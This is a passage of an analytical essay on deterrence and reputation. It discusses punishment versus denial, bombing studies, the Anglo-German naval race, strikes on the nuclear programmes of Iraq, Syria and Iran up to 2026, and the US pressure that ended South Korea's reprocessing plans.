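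- A state that had yielded in the previous year was more than two and a half times as likely to face a challenge as one that had not yielded for ten years. It was still more than twice as likely after they allowed for how many disputes it had been involved in.
- When they left out the state that had won the earlier concession, a retreat still raised the chance of a challenge by about 60%.
- A state that had yielded over territory was more than fifteen times as likely to face a new territorial challenge. Yielding over other matters had a much smaller effect on territorial challenges, one that could have been due to chance.
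- A state that had not won a fight in ten years was 50% more likely to face a challenge than one that had won the year before.

The difference between territorial and other disputes supports the condition that observers must see the cases as similar. The finding on uninvolved states matters most to anyone who wants to impress third parties, because it is hard to explain as the winner making further demands.

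These are correlations, however. A problem such as a weakening army or unrest at home can make a government yield and may also attract the next challenger, even one that never heard of the retreat. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo control for military capability, alliances and geography, and in one test for any lasting difference between pairs of states, but these controls could all miss a temporary weakness. A victory may also show strength as much as resolve. The data cover military incidents, not weapons programmes, so they are only indirect evidence of whether tolerating one rival's build-up encourages another's.

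Civil conflicts resemble the twenty towns more closely, because a government may face several separatist groups that watch how it treats the first. In an article for the website War on the Rocks, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo report that governments that make concessions to separatists face more challenges afterwards than governments that hold firm. A critic replied there that the United States need not intervene in one country to coerce another, but accepted that a state's record probably influences its adversaries. The two sides are therefore closer than their titles suggest, and neither supports fighting over every issue, everywhere, for the sake of reputation.

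### States or leaders

A change of leader did not erase the effect of a past retreat on a country's reputation. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo compared retreats by leaders still in office with retreats by leaders who had since left, and found that the two had statistically indistinguishable effects on later challenges. This suggests that reputation does not belong only to the leader, so a new government may also benefit from a predecessor's firmness.

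Danielle Lupton, in *Reputation for Resolve* (2020), argues that leaders acquire reputations of their own, and do so early. She ran experiments in which participants judged a foreign leader over several rounds of a dispute. She also studied how Khrushchev saw Eisenhower and Kennedy. In her account, a new leader's first statements and actions shape how opponents interpret later ones, and a leader who at first appears irresolute finds that impression hard to correct.

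The two findings are compatible, because a leader can inherit a country's record and still add to it. But participants in an experiment have little else to go on, whereas a real government knows its rival's army, allies and interests. Lupton's results are therefore stronger evidence that people form early impressions than that these impressions decide whether a state goes ahead with a challenge. Khrushchev reportedly judged Kennedy weak after they met in Vienna in June 1961, and sixteen months later Kennedy faced Soviet missiles in Cuba. But Khrushchev had other reasons to send them, including a large American lead in nuclear weapons and the wish to protect Cuba from an invasion.

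## Punishment and denial compared

An established actor needs a reputation for resolve mainly when it would rather not carry out its threat. It needs less of a reputation if it only threatens to defend itself well, because it would want to do that anyway. The political scientist Glenn Snyder built a theory on this difference in *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), which distinguished deterrence by punishment from deterrence by denial. A shopkeeper who promises to prosecute every burglar relies on punishment, while one who fits steel shutters relies on denial.

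### When a build-up is worth starting

A rising actor that weighs expected gains against expected losses will build if

*p* × *G* > *C* + *F*

Here *p* is the chance that the build-up succeeds, *G* is the gain from success, and *C* is the cost of building. *F* is the expected punishment, the size of the punishment multiplied by the rising actor's estimate of its probability. Not building is worth 0. Schaub (2009) likewise describes denial as lowering the benefits of defiance and punishment as raising its costs.

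Suppose the gain from a project is 10, the cost is 2, and the project is certain to succeed if nobody interferes. The established actor threatens a punishment of 12, which is more than the gain, but the rising actor sees only a 50% chance of being punished. The expected punishment is 6, which raises the total expected cost to 8, still less than the gain, so the rising actor builds. If the established actor instead threatens no punishment but has a 90% chance of defeating the project, the expected gain falls to 1, less than the cost of 2, so the rising actor doesn't build.

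This comparison favours denial because it assumes a 90% chance of defeat but only a 50% chance of punishment. A 50% chance of defeat would not have stopped the project, and a punishment of 12 would have stopped it if the rising actor had thought it 90% likely. With these numbers, punishment works once its probability reaches two in three, and denial works once the chance of defeat reaches 80%. If denial has an advantage, it must be because rivals find it easier to believe or governments find it easier to carry out.

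A larger prize makes both methods harder.

| What the established actor needs | Gain of 10 | Gain of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected punishment, with no denial | 8 | 98 |
| Chance of defeating the project, with no punishment | 80% | 98% |
| Expected punishment, on top of a 90% chance of defeat | none | 8 |

If the punishment has an even chance of being carried out, it has to grow from 16 to 196 to deter the larger project. The 90% chance of defeat that stopped the smaller project now leaves an expected gain of 10 against a cost of 2, so the established actor has to cut the chance of success from one in ten to one in fifty. But using either method reduces how much of the other is needed. Once denial has reduced the expected gain from 100 to 10, an expected punishment of 8 is enough.

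The formula also assumes that the rising actor loses nothing by holding back. In *Understanding Deterrence* (2018), a review for the American research institute RAND, Mazarr argues that aggressors are driven as often by a desperate sense that they must act as by opportunity. If the rising actor would lose 5 by holding back, it will start a project that is 90% likely to fail, since losing 1 on average is better than losing 5. Mazarr also warns that leaders who have already decided to act tend to overrate their chances, as Japan's did in 1941 when they convinced themselves they could win a war against the United States.

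### Which threat is easier to believe

In the basic game, the established actor loses 8 when it accepts a build-up. If it responded with a pure punishment, such as sinking a few of the rival's merchant ships, it might lose another 1 and end up with −9, with the new weapons untouched. However small that extra loss is, punishing leaves the established actor worse off, so the threat fails Selten's test unless the actor would lose something by backing down or wants to deter later rivals. A defence that made the weapons useless at a loss of 3 would leave it with −3 instead of −8, so it would put up that defence even if it had never threatened anything.

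Most of the classic studies that Mazarr reviews also consider denial more reliable than punishment. An attacker can see the troops in its path, but it may persuade itself that the defender will not carry out a punishment that could lead to a wider war. Troops can contribute to denial even if they would eventually lose. In 1959 Snyder judged that American forces in Europe could not hold any territory against a full Soviet attack, but he still thought they were more than a tripwire, because the Soviets would have needed a large attack to defeat them and could not count on a quick seizure. RAND's *Deterring Russia and Iran* treats the ability to reinforce quickly as a signal of denial and extra strike forces as a signal of punishment.

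Punishment requires knowing whom to punish. The historian Lawrence Freedman, in his introduction to the volume that reprints Mazarr's review, points out that this is difficult with cyber-operations and proxy forces, whereas protection works against any attacker. With a build-up, the established actor usually knows who is responsible but may not know how far the work has gone. That uncertainty is a bigger problem for denial than for punishment, because a government can punish a rival for building at all, but it cannot destroy a plant it has not found or outbuild a programme without some idea of its size.

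Some punishments are reversible. A government can lift a trade ban, which gives the target a reason to comply, but it can't bring back people killed by bombs. Denial often leaves behind weapons that could also be used to attack, and Mazarr warns that forces deployed to deter can convince a rival that an attack is coming. Punishment can also cause escalation by making the target so desperate that war looks like its only option.

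A threat of punishment also costs little as long as it works, whereas the established actor has to pay for denial even if nobody tests it. A one-off cost of 3 is well below a loss of 8, but a defence that costs 1 every year will have cost as much as that loss after eight years, and the rival can spend those years looking for a way around it.

Some actions both deny and punish. Destroying a facility denies the rival its weapon and also punishes it through loss of life and other damage. In the example with a gain of 10 and a cost of 2, suppose there is a 60% chance of an attack that ends the project and does further harm worth 6. The expected gain falls to 4 and the expected punishment is 3.6, so the rising actor holds back because it would lose 1.6 on average by building. Neither effect alone would be enough, since building would still be worth 2 with only the denial and 4.4 with only the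 punishment.

### Evidence from bombing

Much of the evidence on the two methods comes from air campaigns. For his book *Bombing to Win* (1996), the American political scientist Robert Pape studied forty of them, from the First World War to the Gulf War of 1991, and asked whether the target in each had accepted the attacker's demands. Pape summed up the results in *Hammer and Anvil* (2022), writing that bombing civilians or the civilian economy has rarely, if ever, made a government give in, and that attacks on leaders have seldom done so. Governments most often gave in once they saw that their military strategy was going to fail.

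Vietnam is a useful comparison because the United States bombed the North in two separate campaigns. The first, from 1965 to 1968, was meant to make North Vietnam end the insurgency in the South, and it achieved nothing. A similar campaign in 1972 got the North to negotiate and halted its operations for several years, although it killed fewer civilians and did less economic damage. Pape attributes the difference to North Vietnam's switch from guerrilla warfare, which bombing could do little to stop, to a conventional invasion, which American aircraft and South Vietnamese troops could stop together. He also finds that successful coercion, including by denial, usually takes nearly as long and costs nearly as much as fighting to the end.

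Horowitz and Reiter (2001), in *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?*, analysed attempts at coercion from the air between 1917 and 1999. Attempts were more likely to succeed when the target's armed forces were vulnerable, but the vulnerability of its civilians made no difference. They counted 19 successes in 53 attempts, according to a passage quoted in The Dish's *How Effective Is Air Power?* (2013).

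Critics have attacked Pape's categories and his scoring. Venable and Lukasik (2021), in *‘Bombing to Win’ at 25*, point out that he counts a campaign as a success only if the enemy gives in long before complete defeat. The bombing of Germany therefore counts as a failure, even though it made the Allied advance much easier. They also find his categories hard to tell apart. An attack on Iraq's electricity supply in 1991, for instance, could weaken its air defences, cut off its leaders and make life harder for civilians.

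Kosovo is a disputed case. In 1999, NATO's attacks on Serbian forces there did little to slow the ethnic cleansing. Venable and Lukasik note that the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milošević, moved towards a settlement only after NATO began attacking targets deep inside Serbia. Pape accepts that this may be the one case in a century where punishing civilians worked, but he gives more weight to Milošević's fear of an invasion, since NATO had moved more than 35,000 combat troops to Kosovo's borders. *Bombing to Win: Pape's Denial in the Nuclear Age*, an Air University article, raises a similar problem about Japan in 1945. The firebombing of Tokyo killed an estimated 100,000 people and drove a seventh of the population out of the city. The article credits punishment with ending the war, but concedes that accounts conflict over whether the firebombing targeted small workshops or the people themselves.

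Even Venable and Lukasik agree that bombing civilians to turn them against their government is unlikely to work. It is less clear how far this finding applies to build-ups. Pape studied campaigns that took place, so he would have missed threats that made a government give in before any bombing, which would be punishment's best results. He also says that bombing an army works best when the dispute is over territory, and a state that is building a reactor has no offensive to defeat. He exempts nuclear weapons from the finding about punishment, because the possible harm is so large that even a small chance of it can bring concessions. In the formula, a punishment of 1,000 that the rising actor thinks only 1% likely still has an expected value of 10, which is enough to stop a project with a gain of 10.

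### The Anglo-German naval race

Before the First World War, Britain used denial against a German naval build-up without using force. Dirk Bönker's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (1914-1918-online, 2015) describes the contest. German laws of 1898 and 1900 provided for a large battle fleet. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who planned it, wanted two large warships for every three British ones, which would give Germany a real chance in a defensive war in the North Sea. Britain also had to guard against France and Russia, so Tirpitz expected it to accept Germany as an equal world power instead of risking its fleet.

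The plan depended on Britain's other rivalries, which soon faded. Britain settled its main colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907, and in between Japan destroyed much of the Russian fleet. But in 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which was so much stronger than earlier battleships that it reduced the value of every existing fleet, including Britain's own large one. Germany began building large ships of the new type, three a year from 1906 and four a year from 1908.

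In March 1909 Reginald McKenna, the minister responsible for the navy, admitted to Parliament that Britain did not know how fast Germany was building warships, as The Spectator (1909) reported. He feared that Germany was ordering ships ahead of schedule. According to a press report in the newspaper archive Papers Past, he expected Germany to have thirteen dreadnoughts by 1911 instead of nine, against Britain's sixteen, and possibly seventeen by April 1912.

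The government had planned four large ships for that year, and Hansard's *Shipbuilding Naval Policy* shows that it had also set out a "contingent" programme. In July McKenna announced that Britain would complete four contingent ships by March 1912. According to The Spectator, he reminded Parliament that Germany had laid down eleven large ships in three years and Britain eight. Winston Churchill, who had opposed the increase, later joked that the navy had asked for six ships, the economists had offered four, and they had compromised on eight.

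The forecast was badly wrong, since Germany had only nine dreadnoughts in service in April 1912. American officials made a comparable mistake about Iraq and started a war because of it. Britain's mistake led it to build some ships that it might otherwise have built later or not at all.

Those ships were expensive. The navy estimates for 1910–11 came to £40.6 million, which McKenna called "gigantic" (Hansard, 1910). To pay for the ships and its social programmes, the government proposed new taxes in the People's Budget, and accepted a constitutional crisis when the House of Lords rejected it. Britain also had to build three ships for every two German ones just to hold Tirpitz to his target ratio.

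When war broke out in 1914, Britain had 45 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers built or under construction, and Germany had 26, four short of Tirpitz's two-thirds ratio. Britain could afford to keep adding ships and Germany could not, so the contest was less close than it looks from the ship counts. Bönker thinks the outcome was clear almost as soon as the race began.

Germany was paying for Europe's largest army as well as its second-largest navy. Its national debt had doubled between 1900 and 1908, and its parliament resisted new taxes. A growing number of critics inside and outside the government argued that Germany could not outspend Britain, was damaging relations with it for nothing, and should put the army first. Battleships could not stop France and Russia from invading by land. Germany passed large army increases in 1912 and 1913.

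Some Germans had expected Britain to attack their fleet in harbour, as it had attacked Copenhagen in 1807 to keep the Danish fleet from Napoleon. Britain did not have to, because battleships take years to build in large shipyards that are hard to hide, which gave it time to respond with ships of its own. Battleships also exist largely to fight other battleships, so each new British ship made the German ones less useful. Many weapons cannot be offset this way. A few nuclear bombs can destroy cities however many the other side has, so the United States could not have cancelled out China's bomb by building more of its own.

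Denial defeated Tirpitz's purpose but did not stop him from building. If only his chance of reaching a useful ratio had mattered, Germany should have given up soon after 1909. But the fleet had become a source of national pride and of work for the shipyards, and Tirpitz argued that Germany had already spent too much to stop. He also had enough influence to block any naval agreement. Talks during the British war minister Richard Haldane's visit to Berlin in 1912 failed partly because neither side would accept a deal to its own disadvantage.

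British naval superiority did not prevent war either. Historians disagree about how much the naval race shaped the policy of Britain, which also had a worldwide empire to consider. Bönker thinks the race did not cause the decision for war in 1914, but that it left both countries more hostile, and that losing it added to the German elite's panic about their country's future as a world power. In his view, Germany would not have taken the risks it did in July 1914 without that panic. Once the war began, Germany turned to submarines to attack British merchant shipping, and these threatened Britain's food supply far more than Tirpitz's battleships ever had.

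## What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

Britain outbuilt the German fleet, but a state cannot cancel out a rival's bomb by building more weapons of its own. To deny the rival a bomb by force, it has to attack the programme before the bomb exists, as several governments have done. These attacks are also evidence about threats, because a government that has to bomb a reactor has failed to deter its rival from building one.

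### The record since 1941

Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities or materials in states without nuclear weapons. Many took place during wars that had started for other reasons. The Allies sabotaged and bombed a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway during the Second World War, Iraq bombed Iran's unfinished reactors at Bushehr in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991.

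In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They counted an attack as seriously considered if a leader or cabinet-level official privately argued for it, so the Kennedy administration's discussions about China qualify. States were more likely to attack, or consider attacking, a state they had already fought, one with a highly autocratic government, or one whose foreign policy interests diverged from their own. Fox and colleagues reran the analysis in 2020 with the original data and code and got the same estimate for earlier fighting. A calculation error is therefore unlikely, but the rerun didn't test whether the data were accurate.

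Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter attackers. This is surprising because, in the basic game, the more an attacker stands to lose by attacking, the less credible its threat is, and American officials did worry about Chinese retaliation against Taiwan. Part of the explanation may be that Fuhrmann and Kreps count a government as having considered an attack even if it then dropped the idea for fear of retaliation.

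In a second study, published in 2011, Fuhrmann and Kreps asked whether attacks delay nuclear programmes. They summarised both studies in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012), when Israel and the United States were discussing an attack on Iran. In a newspaper article from the same debate, *Attacking Iran won't stop nukes*, they concluded that force is far less likely to delay a bomb than its advocates admit. If sanctions failed, they preferred to deter Iran from using a bomb.

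Any estimate of what an attack achieved depends on what the target would have done without it, which nobody can observe. Suppose a programme has eight years of work left at its present pace, and an attack destroys three years' worth. Eleven years of work then remain at that pace, but the attack may also change the pace.

| Pace after the attack | Years until the bomb | Compared with no attack |
|---|---|---|
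| Three quarters of the old pace | 14.7 | 6.7 years later |
| Unchanged | 11 | 3 years later |
| 38% faster | 8 | No difference |
| Twice as fast | 5.5 | 2.5 years earlier |

The damage is the same in every row. An attack may slow down a government that has to move its work into tunnels, but it may lead one that had been half-hearted about a bomb to hire more scientists. Satellite images can help estimate the three years, but the eight years and the new pace depend on what the target's leaders intended.

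Attackers also choose their targets. Bombing will look less effective than it is if they mostly attack the programmes of determined enemies, which would have recovered fastest from any setback, and more effective if they mostly attack weak programmes that were likely to fail anyway. There are too few cases for statistics to do much to separate these possibilities.

### Iraq's reactor, 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs, and wanted to strike before the reactor began operating, since bombing it later could have scattered radioactive material. The raid did not destroy the highly enriched fuel France had already delivered, and Iraq kept nearly all its nuclear scientists.

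American officials later credited the raid with sparing them a nuclear-armed Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. Dick Cheney, the secretary of defence during that war, thanked the Israeli pilots for making his job easier. Amos Yadlin, a retired Israeli general who had flown on the raid, wrote in 2012 that neither Iraq nor Syria had ever fully resumed its programme after an Israeli attack. The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* called his claim about Iraq at best deeply misleading, citing research by Malfrid Braut-Hegghammer, Dan Reiter and Richard Betts.

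Braut-Hegghammer argues that Iraq had no focused weapons programme before Israel's raid destroyed its reactor. Iraq was acquiring skills and equipment that might one day have been useful for a bomb, and French technicians and international inspectors could watch what it did with the reactor. The raid convinced Iraq's leaders that they needed their own deterrent. They gave the effort more money and a clear aim, and turned to enriching uranium, which they could do in secret. Inspectors did not discover this work until after the Gulf War.

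If she is right, the attack sped up Iraq's pursuit of a bomb. By 1991 Iraq was close to being able to make one. After invading Kuwait in 1990, it had begun a crash effort to extract bomb material from its reactor fuel, including the French fuel that had survived the raid.

Cheney and Braut-Hegghammer can both be partly right. Iraq did not have a bomb in 1991, and without Israel's raid it might have made plutonium by then if it had expelled the French and the inspectors. The war with Iran, which began in 1980, might have led Iraq to expand its programme even without the raid. But the programme grew after the raid, until a much larger war and the years of inspections that followed stopped it. The evidence that Israel delayed the reactor is therefore far better than the evidence that it delayed the bomb.

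Iraq had ample warning that its reactor might be attacked. In 1979 saboteurs damaged parts for it in a French port, and in September 1980 Iranian aircraft bombed the site but did little damage. Israel pressed France to end the project but never gave Iraq a public ultimatum, because naming a date and a target would have helped Iraqi air defences. American planners had had the same worry about China. Prime Minister Menachem Begin announced only after Israel's own raid that Israel would not let an enemy develop weapons of mass destruction against it.

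Begin tried to build a reputation, as the chain store does, with an announcement backed by the raid. His success is hard to measure, because a government that quietly dropped the idea of a reactor would leave little trace. At least one government went ahead but tried to hide the work.

### Syria's reactor, 2007

Syria built its reactor in the desert near the Euphrates, in a building designed to look harmless. It left the site without the kind of air defences that protected Iraq's Osirak reactor, because missiles would have drawn attention. According to American intelligence, North Korea helped to build the reactor. Israel discovered it when it was almost complete and asked the United States to bomb it. President George W. Bush refused because his intelligence agencies could not confirm that the reactor was part of a weapons programme. Another reason was that he had gone to war in Iraq four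 years earlier over weapons that did not exist. Israeli aircraft destroyed the building on 6 September 2007.

Israel did not acknowledge the attack until 2018. This let the Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad, deny that he had lost a reactor, so he would lose less face by not retaliating than if Israel had boasted publicly. Syria cleared the ruins, put up another building on the site, and let inspectors visit once. In 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concluded that the destroyed building had very likely been a reactor.

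Israel did not attack again because it knew of no replacement to bomb. Syria had depended on a foreign supplier, and exposure made another secret delivery much harder. It also lacked a large body of engineers who could switch to enrichment, as Iraq's engineers had. Civil war broke out in 2011, and the Islamic State later captured the area around the site. The raid seems to have stopped the project for at least the first few years, but nobody can separate its later effect from that of the war.

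Syria's secrecy suggests that the Israeli threat was credible, since Assad would have had less reason to hide a reactor he expected Israel to tolerate. But even a credible threat does not deter a government that expects to avoid detection. Assad apparently thought he could finish the reactor in time, and he nearly did.

### Iran, June 2025

Iran was a much harder target than Iraq or Syria. It could mine, convert and enrich uranium at several sites, and it made its own centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas). It also had thousands of people who knew how to do the work, and bombing could not destroy that knowledge.

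Iran's most important asset was the uranium it had already enriched. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran held 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. The percentage is the share of uranium-235, the type that sustains a chain reaction. It takes about 140 kg of natural uranium to contain one kilogram of uranium-235, but only 1.7 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, or 1.1 kg at 90%, the usual level for weapons. Enrichment to 60% therefore removes almost all the unwanted metal, and a fairly small plant could remove the rest. The stock contained about 265 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA's rule of thumb is 25 kg for one bomb, so this was enough for about ten if Iran enriched it further and lost none in the process.

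On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) recounts that inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that day. The United States joined on 22 June, attacking Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, and the fighting stopped two days later.

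Estimates of the delay differed widely. American officials put it at around two years, while a leaked assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency put it at a few months. Iran at first called the damage superficial and later called it serious. All these sources had reasons to slant their accounts, but they may also have been measuring different things. Rebuilding centrifuge halls could take years, whereas enriching a hidden stock of uranium from 60% to 90% in a small workshop could take far less time.

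### The war that began in February 2026

Eight months later, the United States and Israel attacked again. American and Iranian negotiators had held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February, with the head of the IAEA present to advise on inspections, and the bombing began on 28 February. President Trump has said that he started the war partly to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. But this was a wider war, in which Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, died, so its results can't be attributed to attacks on nuclear sites alone.

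IAEA inspectors left Iran in June 2025 and have seen very little since. The table shows what the agency had established by June 2026, mostly from commercial satellite images, and what it could not check.

| Site or material | Established | Not verified |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow | The attacks of June 2025 affected all three plants; entrance buildings at the main Natanz plant had new damage by 3 March 2026 | The condition of the plants and the centrifuges |
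| Heavy-water plant at Khondab | Severe damage, visible on 29 March 2026 | |
| Declared enrichment plant at Isfahan | | Its location and contents, and Iran's statement that it came under attack |
| Bushehr power station | Damage to a structure about 350 metres from the reactor; inspectors visited in June 2026 | |
| 440.9 kg of uranium at 60% | Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg before the attacks | Where it is and how much is left |

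The strikes of 2025 destroyed or badly damaged all three Iranian enrichment plants known to be operating, according to Murphy (2026) in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. Hindustan Times' *Iran nuclear program*, a round-up of expert assessments from March, concludes that the two campaigns set the programme back without dismantling it, and that Iran had already begun to rebuild. Gulf News' *Satellite images show surge in construction at Iran’s deeply buried Pickaxe Mountain* reports that one American institute has identified a hardened structure at Natanz that still appears intact. The institute thinks Iran probably meant it for large-scale enrichment.

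A ceasefire began on 8 April and collapsed on 8 July. In November the United States carried out limited strikes on Iranian air defences while Tehran was studying Qatari proposals for reviving the nuclear talks, according to Associated Press' *US carries out fresh strikes on Iran* (2026). CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reported that by early December Iran was still refusing to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, a major oil route, until the United States met seven conditions. The American navy was blockading Iranian ports, and oil prices were more than 30% above their pre-war level. Trump said that new Israeli strikes would "make sense" once Israel had formed a government.

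The cost of attacking, *c* in the basic game, includes retaliation, which in this case lasted for months and also hurt countries that had taken no part in the attack. The benefit is uncertain as long as nobody knows what happened to the uranium.

### Losing sight of the uranium

Before the attacks, inspectors could measure Iran's declared stock. In July 2025 Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. In September it agreed on procedures for new inspections, but cancelled the agreement in November, on the day the IAEA's board passed another resolution against Iran. In February 2026 the IAEA noticed regular traffic at the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored its most enriched uranium. Iran refused the agency's request to visit.

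In September 2026 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Murphy, 2026). Twenty-three of the board's 35 members voted in favour, and China, Russia and Niger voted against. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that new sanctions are unlikely because Russia and China can veto them. In the quarter before the board's November meeting, the IAEA inspected only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. Four Western governments complained that the agency had lost track of the uranium for a year and a half.

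Iran's refusal to show inspectors where its uranium is does not prove that it is making a bomb, because the information might also show the United States and Israel what to bomb next. Both countries have already bombed Iran. Coe and Vaynman found the same obstacle to arms control in general. Iran told the IAEA in February 2026 that inspections would be inconsistent with its "essential security considerations". Its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, later said that the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

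But the loss of inspectors undoes part of what the attacks achieved. The bombing reduced Iran's capacity to enrich uranium, but it also made it harder to find out whether Iran was rebuilding that capacity. As in the example of secret building, poorer detection makes the United States and Israel more likely both to miss a real bomb programme and to go to war over an imaginary one.

### Digging deeper

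One unknown is Pickaxe Mountain, an underground site just south of Natanz. Iran began work there in 2020 and said it would make centrifuges at the site. International inspectors have never been inside. Arab News' *Is Iran’s Pickaxe Mountain beyond the reach of US bunker-busters?* cites estimates that parts of it lie under 80 to 100 metres of granite, possibly deeper than Fordow and out of reach of the largest American conventional bombs. Neither Israel nor the United States attacked it in June 2025.

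*New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (Bermudez, 2026) found more construction at Pickaxe Mountain in 2026 than at any earlier time. Israeli intelligence says Iran moved centrifuges into the mountain in autumn 2025. The images neither support nor refute this claim, according to a statement quoted in The Times of Israel's *Iran said to step up work at Pickaxe Mountain*, and the continuing construction suggests that the site cannot yet enrich uranium.

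Building a nuclear site deeper underground can make a threat to attack it no longer credible. Suppose the established actor loses 8 if it accepts a build-up, as in the basic game. If it attacks, it loses 3 whether or not the attack succeeds, and another 8 if the attack fails. At a shallow site, where three attacks in four succeed, the average loss from attacking is 3 + ¼ × 8 = 5, so the established actor attacks. If digging deeper lowers the chance of success to one in four, the average loss rises to 3 + ¾ × 8 = 9, so it accepts the build-up. The threat is credible only if the chance of success is above three in eight.

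A rival is therefore tempted to attack a half-finished tunnel before the chance of success drops. *Why the US and Israel have not struck Iran's Pickaxe Mountain* (Ben-Yishai, 2026) gives some reasons why the site had not been attacked by July. An attack would need proof of nuclear activity inside, a new stock of American bunker-busting bombs, and aim accurate to within metres. Bombing the entrances shut instead would not destroy what is inside, but would force Iran to dig it out. The United States also appears to be developing new ways of reaching deep sites, so Iran cannot be sure that 100 metres will be enough.

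In July, Trump publicly warned that he might strike the mountain if there was no agreement. After two campaigns, Iran had little reason to doubt that he was willing to attack, yet in September an analyst at the American think tank CSIS told Arab News that construction was at its highest level ever. Eslami says that Iran built its underground sites because of American and Israeli threats. This explanation is convenient for him, but it fits the timing of the latest work. The threats seem to have led Iran to protect its programme rather than give it up.

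### What the earlier threats against Iran did

For years before 2025, American and Israeli leaders had said that they would not let Iran have a nuclear weapon. Their eventual attack was not plainly a failure of deterrence, because Iran had not built a weapon. It had enriched uranium only to 60%, short of what a weapon usually needs. A *red line* is the stated point in a build-up at which a threat will take effect. If the line is drawn at the weapon itself, a rival is free to do everything short of building one. Iran expanded its programme a great deal within that limit, especially after the United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement.

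Western officials suspect that Iran had a secret weapons programme until 2003, the year the United States invaded neighbouring Iraq. Iran denies ever having sought a bomb. If fear of an attack ended the programme, the threat of attack had one large success before it failed, but the timing alone does not prove that fear was the cause.

The attacks of 2025 and 2026 have given Iranian advocates of a bomb a new argument, that a state with nuclear weapons would not have been attacked. Hindustan Times reports that hardliners called more openly for a weapon in March 2026, and that one prominent figure, Mohammad Javad Larijani, urged Iran to suspend its membership of the NPT. In September 2025 Iran had declared that it was willing to stay in the treaty, which the head of the IAEA noted with relief in a statement (IAEA, 2025). Iran was still a member in the autumn of 2026.

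The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave with three months' notice. If Iran gave notice, it would in effect be announcing a build-up and inviting an attack before the three months were over. By remaining a member but keeping inspectors out, it gets most of the secrecy that leaving would provide without the announcement. Its continued membership is therefore weak evidence that the attacks have made it more cautious.

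Other governments could draw opposite conclusions from the attacks on Iran. A government that has not begun a programme now has a reason not to start, because Iran suffered two bombing campaigns in nine months despite its size, deep tunnels and thousands of scientists. One already close to a bomb may decide to hurry, because North Korea tested its first device in 2006 and has not suffered such an attack. But North Korea's conventional weapons may have protected it more than its bomb did. Iraq's secret enrichment work came to light only ten years after the strike on Osirak, and a similar decision today could stay hidden for as long.

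## How the result depends on who threatens whom

Iran kept digging underground nuclear sites while two enemies threatened to bomb it. In the 1970s South Korea gave up a plant that could have made plutonium for bombs, although at first the United States had threatened only to withhold a loan. South Korea had far more to lose than Iran by angering Washington, because American troops protected it from North Korea and American credit paid for its reactors.

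### South Korea, 1974 to 1976

President Park Chung-hee began a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s because he doubted that the United States would protect South Korea. In 1970 the Nixon administration had decided, despite his objections, to withdraw 20,000 of the 63,000 US troops there. In *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976*, a collection of declassified records, Burr adds that the fall of South Vietnam in 1975 may have made Park more determined.

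Park needed a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel, and arranged to buy a small one from France. When the South Korean ambassador argued it was too small to matter, an American official told him it could produce 20 kg of plutonium in a year of uninterrupted work. That is enough for about three bombs like the one dropped on Nagasaki. The ambassador called the point "devastating", but his government still refused to cancel the order.

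In *Korean Reprocessing*, a memo to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, Habib and Lord (1975) recommended a tougher warning to South Korea. If it went ahead with reprocessing, it would lose $249 million in American credits for a power reactor and put future nuclear cooperation at risk. They did not propose threatening the alliance. They suspected that Seoul was partly bluffing, and that Seoul thought Washington was bluffing too.

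The threat was believable because the United States would lose little more than some reactor sales by withholding the credits. The administration also could not promise to relent, because it shared the decision with Congress, where committees had warned that they were unlikely to approve the credits unless South Korea cancelled the plant.

The weak point was that South Korea could have bought reactors from other sellers. But Canada had a veto over the reprocessing of fuel from the reactors it supplied, and France agreed not to object if Seoul cancelled. Kissinger later agreed with Canada's foreign minister that the allies had dealt the programme a "knockout blow", according to History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*.

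The Diplomat's *South Korea’s First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023) reports that in December 1975 South Korea also asked for "concrete information" about the nuclear help it would get in return for cancelling. It ended its talks with France in January 1976 and suspended the weapons programme that December. Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* reports that Washington even threatened to break off the alliance.

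### Taiwan and West Germany

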